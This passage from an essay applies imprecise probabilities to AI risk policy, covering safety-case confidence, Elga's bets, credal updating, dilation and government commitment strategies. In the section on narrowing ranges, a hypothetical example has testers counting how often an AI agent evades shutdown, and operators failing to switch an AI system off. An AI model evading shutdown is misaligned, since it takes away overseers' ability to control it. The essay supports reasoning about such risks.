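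Each of the three claims needs good evidence and a supporting assumption, such as that the evidence comes from a reliable source. That makes six components. The seventh is the assumption that the claims together are enough to prove the conclusion.

If the components are independent and all of them have to hold, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of the seven confidences. To reach 95% overall with equal confidence p in each,

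p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.27%.

Barrett and colleagues also use a more conservative method, which adds up the doubts. The seven doubts may total at most 5%:

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 99.29%.

Both methods therefore require about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues consider this very hard to achieve, especially for claims about future events. With illustrative confidences of 60 to 90% per component, multiplication gives only 17% overall. The doubts add up to 150%, so the conservative method cannot guarantee any overall confidence. A complete safety case would contain many more components, and if 70 all had to hold, each would need about 99.93% confidence.

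The paper lists independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding up the doubts doesn't require it. The chance that at least one component fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, however they are related. Multiplication does require independence, which is doubtful here because the same staff and budget may support all three claims. If the components always failed together, 95% confidence in each would give 95% overall. The 99.3% figure is therefore always enough, but not always necessary.

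The calculation also assumes a single chain in which every component is essential. A developer could do better with separate arguments for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both are unsound is only 4%. A low total can also reflect careful work, because a team that writes down more of its assumptions has more doubts to count. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who devised the method, allow analysts to raise the result to correct for this, but the adjustment is subjective. They also advise using the numbers mainly for less critical systems, which do not include systems that could cause a catastrophe.

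Even 95% confidence in a safety case may not satisfy a risk limit. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of an argument that the probability of catastrophe is at most 5%. If the argument is wrong, the probability could be anything up to 100%, so the overall probability could be as high as

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100% = 9.75%.

The developer could narrow this gap by showing how bad the risk would be if the argument failed. Barrett and colleagues also stress the choice between a strong claim, such as "the system poses no cyber risk", and a weaker one that gives a maximum probability for a specified amount of harm. A developer can usually be more confident in the weaker claim.

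Executives who decide whether to release an AI system may have little technical training, so Barrett and colleagues recommend showing them confidence visually instead of in text wherever possible. One existing tool colours each claim in a diagram of the argument by how confident the analysts are in it. This makes the weakest claim easy to find, but colours can be as ambiguous as probability words. An executive who sees seven green boxes may assume that the case is strong, but if green means 98% and the claims are independent, the chance that all seven are true is only 87%. The diagram should therefore print the percentage in each box and the overall figure at the top.

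## Decisions in sequence and new evidence

A government that regulates AI makes many decisions over many years and learns more between them. If it uses a probability range, a series of choices that are each reasonable can together be certain to waste money, and new evidence can widen the range.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga objects to imprecise credences with two bets on some claim H, such as rain tomorrow.

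| Bet | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Against H | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| On H | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Gain $5 | Gain $5 |

Someone offers you the bet against H and, as soon as you have decided, the bet on H. You know in advance that you will be offered both, you learn nothing about H in between, and you care only about money. Refusing both makes no sense, because taking both gains you $5 whether or not H is true.

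If you assign H a single probability p, the expected value in dollars is 15 − 25p for the bet against H and 25p − 10 for the bet on H. The first is worth taking when p is below 60% and the second when p is above 40%, so you will always want at least one of them. If you instead assign H an interval of 10 to 80%, the expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for the bet against H and from −$7.50 to $10 for the bet on H. Under maximality and E-admissibility, you may refuse each bet when it is offered and so end up with no money from either.

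You could avoid this by judging every bet at the midpoint of the interval, 45%. But a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth $45 to you, and Elga thinks someone whose evidence doesn't support an exact probability has no reason to accept an exact price. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that gamma-maximin also avoids the loss if you look ahead. If you took the bet against H, you would then take the bet on H too, because that turns a worst-case expected value of −$5 into a certain $5. If you refused the first bet, you would also refuse the second. Because you can foresee this, you take both.

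### A pause that the next government cancels

Governments can waste money in the same way. Suppose the full pause from the earlier four-action example takes two years, costs 4 units a year and does nothing unless completed. A completed pause has an expected loss of 8 + 10p, compared with 100p for letting companies proceed, so starting one is worthwhile if p is above about 8.9%. After the first year, the government has already spent 4 units, so finishing is worthwhile if p is above about 4.4%.

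An interval of 1 to 20% contains both break-even probabilities. Maximality therefore lets one government start the pause and the next cancel it, even if the evidence hasn't changed. The expected loss is then 4 + 100p, which is 4 units worse than never pausing, whatever p is. This couldn't happen if both governments used the same precise credence, because any p high enough to justify starting the pause is also high enough to justify finishing it.

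Some defenders of imprecise credences would choose among whole plans before the first decision. Maximality then rules out the plan of starting and then cancelling, since never starting is better at every p. It also rules out refusing both of Elga's bets, since accepting both is better at every p. The difficulty is getting people to keep to the plan. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money and is offered the bet on H. The bet pays the same whether or not she has already refused the bet against H, so Elga sees no reason for her earlier refusal to oblige her to accept. Resolute choice theorists answer that, in some situations, people who keep to their plans do better by their own standards than people who don't.

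A newly elected minister has even less reason than Sally to follow the plan, because someone else made it. But unlike Sally, a government that abandons its plans loses the trust of companies and other countries. A government can also turn the plan into a single decision by passing and funding both years of the pause in one law. A successor could still repeal the law, but couldn't cancel the pause just by failing to renew it.

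Another reply is to let past choices constrain later ones. In one version, your beliefs change to fit what you did. Refusing the bet against H narrows your interval from 10–80% to 60–80%, so you then accept the bet on H. Elga objects that on this view, wearing a rain poncho should make you confident that it will rain. The idea is even worse for a government, because a minister who started a pause to please voters would commit the government to believing that AI is more dangerous than it had thought, although nobody had learned anything about AI.

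A better version of the rule doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs and forbids only sequences of choices that are worse than some alternative whatever happens. Elga's point about Sally applies here too, but a government can adopt such a rule for its own reasons. Before a minister cancelled a half-finished policy, the finance ministry could check whether, at every probability in the range, starting and then cancelling it would be worse than never starting. Its officials could do this without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

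The remaining option is to accept the loss. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an argument like Elga's would also show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. Losing 4 units may be acceptable if it lets new leaders use their own judgement where the evidence settles nothing. But if successive governments started and cancelled the pause three times, they would gain nothing and lose 12 units, more than the 8 they would lose by completing it.

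A decision rule that handles Elga's bets may still fail in other cases. In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) proposes a rule that gives the right answer for the bets, then constructs a more complicated series of choices that is harder for defenders of imprecise credences to answer.

### Updating each probability in the range

When new evidence arrives, someone with a credal set applies Bayes' theorem to each distribution in it separately. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The odds of catastrophe then triple in every distribution. A range of 1 to 20% becomes 2.9 to 42.9%, because odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99 and odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4.

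The new range, about 3 to 43%, is more than twice as wide in percentage points, but the odds at the top are about 25 times the odds at the bottom, as they were before the test. On a scale of log-odds, where multiplying the odds by three always moves a probability the same distance, the range has shifted without changing width. A range can therefore widen in percentage points after a bad result without the analysts having become more confused.

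This table shows how evidence of different strengths would affect the choice among the four AI policies, assuming the evidence doesn't change what the policies cost or how well they work. In the table, p is the probability of catastrophe if companies proceed.

| Result of the test | New range for p | Policies that could still be best |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 1–20% | Proceed, safeguards or full pause |
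| 3 times as likely if catastrophe is coming | 3–43% | Proceed, safeguards or full pause |
| 7 times as likely if catastrophe is coming | 6.6–64% | Safeguards or full pause |
| 15 times as likely if catastrophe is coming | 13–79% | Full pause |
| 3 times as likely if it is not | 0.3–7.7% | Proceed or safeguards |
| 4 times as likely if it is not | 0.3–5.9% | Proceed |

A bad result that triples the odds leaves the government with the same three options, while a good result that is only slightly stronger evidence would settle the choice. Officials can work this out before they fund a test, and they should know by then if even its worst result couldn't rule out proceeding.

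### What narrows a range

Evidence can't narrow a range of 0 to 100% in this way. If a distribution gives H a probability of h, and the evidence is k times as likely if H is true as if it is false, the updated probability is

kh / (kh + 1 − h).

The updated probability is 0 when h is 0, and 1 when h is 1. As h rises from 0 to 1, it takes every value in between, so the new range is again 0 to 100%, however strong the evidence. Excluding exactly 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the range still contains values as close to them as you like. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

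Walley thought this result appropriate for complete ignorance, and noted that people who start with slightly less extreme ranges can still learn. For example, evidence that multiplies the odds by 1,000 moves a range of 0.1–99.9% to about 50–99.9999%. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that a range of 0–100% is never a legitimate state of belief. An AI analyst therefore has to defend some lower limit above zero before looking at new evidence, even if that limit is only one in a million.

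The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possible remedy, discarding distributions that made the observed evidence very unlikely, but says it needs more work. An example shows why. Suppose a warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the analyst discards every distribution that gave the sign less than half the highest probability any of them gave it, only those with h of at least 25% remain, and after updating, the range is 50 to 100%. One ambiguous sign has raised the bottom of the range from 0 to 50%, mostly because the analyst chose "half" as the cut-off.

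Evidence reliably narrows a range when it raises the low probabilities and lowers the high ones, as repeated trials do. Suppose testers want to know how often an AI agent evades shutdown. One distribution in their credal set is equivalent to having seen 1 evasion in 100 trials, and another to having seen 20 in 100, so their range for the probability of evasion on the next trial is 1–20%. They then run 900 trials and see 45 evasions. The two estimates become 46 and 65 in 1,000, so the range shrinks to 4.6–6.5%.

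Researchers can't run repeated trials of an AI catastrophe, but they can run them for some of the steps that might lead to one, and the results can narrow a probability range. A range also narrows when someone finds a mistake in the argument for one of its ends. If a low end of 1% depends on operators always being able to switch an AI system off, and tests show that they can't, analysts should discard it.

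### White's coin

New evidence can also turn a single probability into a wide range. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about a claim H, so your range for it is 0 to 100%. Jack, who knows whether H is true, paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. He then writes whichever of "H" and "not H" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin lands with "H" showing, so you learn that it landed heads if and only if H is true.

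Before the toss, your credence in heads was 50%. Now that "H" has shown, the only possibilities left are "heads and H" and "tails and not H". A distribution that gives H a probability of h gave them probabilities of ½h and ½(1 − h) before the toss. These add up to ½, so the new probability of heads is ½h ÷ ½ = h. Your interval for heads is now the same as your interval for H, 0 to 100%. Philosophers call this widening dilation. If "not H" had shown, the new probability of heads would have been 1 − h, which also runs from 0 to 100%.

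White considers this absurd. According to the Reflection Principle, proposed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, if you know what you will rationally believe later, you should believe it now. You know your interval for heads will be 0 to 100% whichever side shows, so you should apparently adopt that interval before the toss, even though you know the coin is fair.

Joyce replies that the two later states of belief are complementary, not identical, although both produce an interval of 0 to 100%. A distribution that assigns H 90% will assign heads 90% if "H" shows and 10% if "not H" shows, while one that assigns H 10% will do the reverse. Every distribution's average over the two outcomes is 50%, so each satisfies the Reflection Principle.

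Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, objects that the two states differ only in how you connect heads with H, and that such differences don't stop the principle from applying to precise credences. Topey also argues that Joyce's reply implies that you started with different beliefs about H and "not H", although you knew nothing about either. Joyce's defenders could accept this, because any distribution that gives H 90% gives "not H" 10%. But they would then have to say that two beliefs can differ even when their intervals are the same.

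Dilation seems less strange once you notice that the writing on the coin is evidence. Seeing "H" would tell you that the coin had landed heads if you were sure that H was true, and tails if you were sure that H was false. Since you are unsure about H, you know that the writing matters but not in which direction. Giving up intervals may not remove the problem, since Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories.

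A regulator could face the same problem. Suppose half of all systems that fail a safety test turn out to be harmless, and the regulator then learns that the latest system to fail is harmless if and only if a disputed theory about its inner workings is true. If the theory had seemed unrelated to the test, the regulator's 50% probability that the system is harmless becomes whatever range it has for the theory.

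### Paying not to know

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if you have precise credences, free evidence can never lower the expected value of a decision. You can always ignore the evidence, and it may lead you to a better choice. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example in which someone who follows gamma-maximin would pay to avoid free evidence.

Ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten marbles in each, but you don't know how many of each color are in either urn. A fair coin decides which urn you draw from, and you may bet on black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. Before you know which urn the coin picked, black has a 50% chance and the bet has an expected value of 1. Once you know, your interval for black widens to 0 to 100%, whichever urn it is. The bet's worst expected value is then −1, so under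 gamma-maximin you refuse it and get 0. You can foresee this, so you would pay anything less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

A minister could have the same reason to block a free study. Suppose companies are equally likely to use either of two AI designs, and a safeguard works on only one of them, but nobody knows which. The safeguard gains 3 units if it works and loses 1 if it doesn't. A minister who follows gamma-maximin would adopt it today, but would refuse it after a study revealed the companies' choice of design.

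Bradley and Steele compare the credal set to a committee. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in one urn, and Mr White is sure that they are all in the other. If Mrs Black could decide alone, she would want to know which urn the bet was on, because she would then bet only on the one she thinks holds the black marbles, for an expected gain of ½ × 3 = 1.5. Mr White would expect the same gain if he could decide alone. But neither controls the committee's later choice, and if the committee bet only on the urn that Mrs Black thinks is all white, she would expect a loss of 0.5. A minister facing an election may likewise want a study but fear how a successor will use it.

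Maximality handles evidence better. Bradley and Steele prove that it always permits you to accept free evidence, although it sometimes also permits you to pay to avoid it. They consider this the best that any plausible rule for imprecise credences can do.

Committing to a choice in advance removes the reason to avoid the evidence. If you promise to bet on black whichever urn the coin toss selects, the bet is worth 1 with or without the information. A government can adopt a safeguard now, fund the study, and state which findings would lead it to withdraw the safeguard. This is better than either waiting for research before acting or deciding early to prevent the research from affecting the decision.

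### Do the rules recommend themselves?

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask whether a decision rule would recommend itself to someone who doesn't yet know which decision they will face. Gamma-maximin can fail this test. Take Ellsberg's urn of 30 red and 60 blue or yellow marbles, and suppose you are equally likely to face either of these choices:

| Choice | Gamma-maximin picks | Gamma-maximin rejects |
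|---|---|---|
| One | £10 if red, otherwise nothing | £11 if blue, otherwise £1 |
| Two | £10 if blue or yellow, otherwise nothing | £1 if blue, otherwise £11 |

Whatever colour comes up, the bets you would take under gamma-maximin pay an average of £5 over the two choices, and the bets you would reject pay an average of £6. So if you apply gamma-maximin before you know which choice you will face, you will plan to take the bets that you would reject under the same rule once you knew.

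E-admissibility and maximality don't undermine themselves in this way, because each rule always permits some strategy that follows it. But E-admissibility often forbids you to rely on conflicting distributions for different possible decisions, or to pick at random among the options it permits. Maximality has the same effect when you have precise credences, covering a wide enough range of decisions, about which ones you will face. In practice, you would have to choose one distribution from your credal set and use it for every decision. Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how far this differs from the view that you should hold a precise credence but may choose which one.

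Their results concern different decisions you might face, not decisions over time. They apply most directly to a ministry that instructs several regulators at once. It could give them all a single working probability from its range, such as 8%, so that one doesn't treat AI as a 2% danger and another as an 18% danger. Keeping the same number from year to year would also prevent the wasted half-pause. At 8% the government would never start the pause, and at 12% it would start and finish it. The ministry should still publish the whole range, because it chose 8% for consistency and the evidence doesn't favour that number.

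### Reversible steps, review dates and commitments

Governments often prefer reversible steps when they are unsure, but a step that a successor can easily cancel should do some good even if it is cancelled. A rule requiring companies to report accidents produces useful information every year, so a government that repeals it after one year has wasted little. A pause in AI development that is cancelled halfway through, however, may achieve nothing. Ministers who expect to leave office before a policy produces benefits should look for steps that help from the start, or else pass the whole policy at once and make it hard to undo.

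Officials should schedule reviews for when they expect new evidence. An annual review makes sense if important test results arrive every year, but a review held only because a new minister has taken office makes it more likely that policy will be reversed without any new information. At each review, officials should record the range, the working probability and what they have learned since the last one. A minister who changes course can then say whether the reason is new evidence, different values or a different working probability. Ministers may legitimately choose a new working probability, but doing so can lead governments to abandon half-finished policies, so they should first check how much work would be wasted.

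Before commissioning a study, a government should ask its experts how likely each result would be if a catastrophe were coming, and how likely if it were not. It can then publish how it will respond to each result. Using the table of test results, it might promise to require at least safeguards after a result that is at least seven times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and to let companies proceed after a result that is at least four times as likely if catastrophe is not coming. A weaker result would leave the current policy in place until the next review. If the experts disagree about those likelihoods, the government should use the lowest ratio any of them can defend, so that nobody can trigger a policy change by exaggerating one result.

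These promises need an exception for discoveries that nobody foresaw, such as a new way for AI systems to cause harm. A minister who uses the exception should have to publish the discovery and explain why the original plan didn't cover it. Later governments can repeal the whole arrangement, but they would have to do so openly, and preferably before they know the next study's result.
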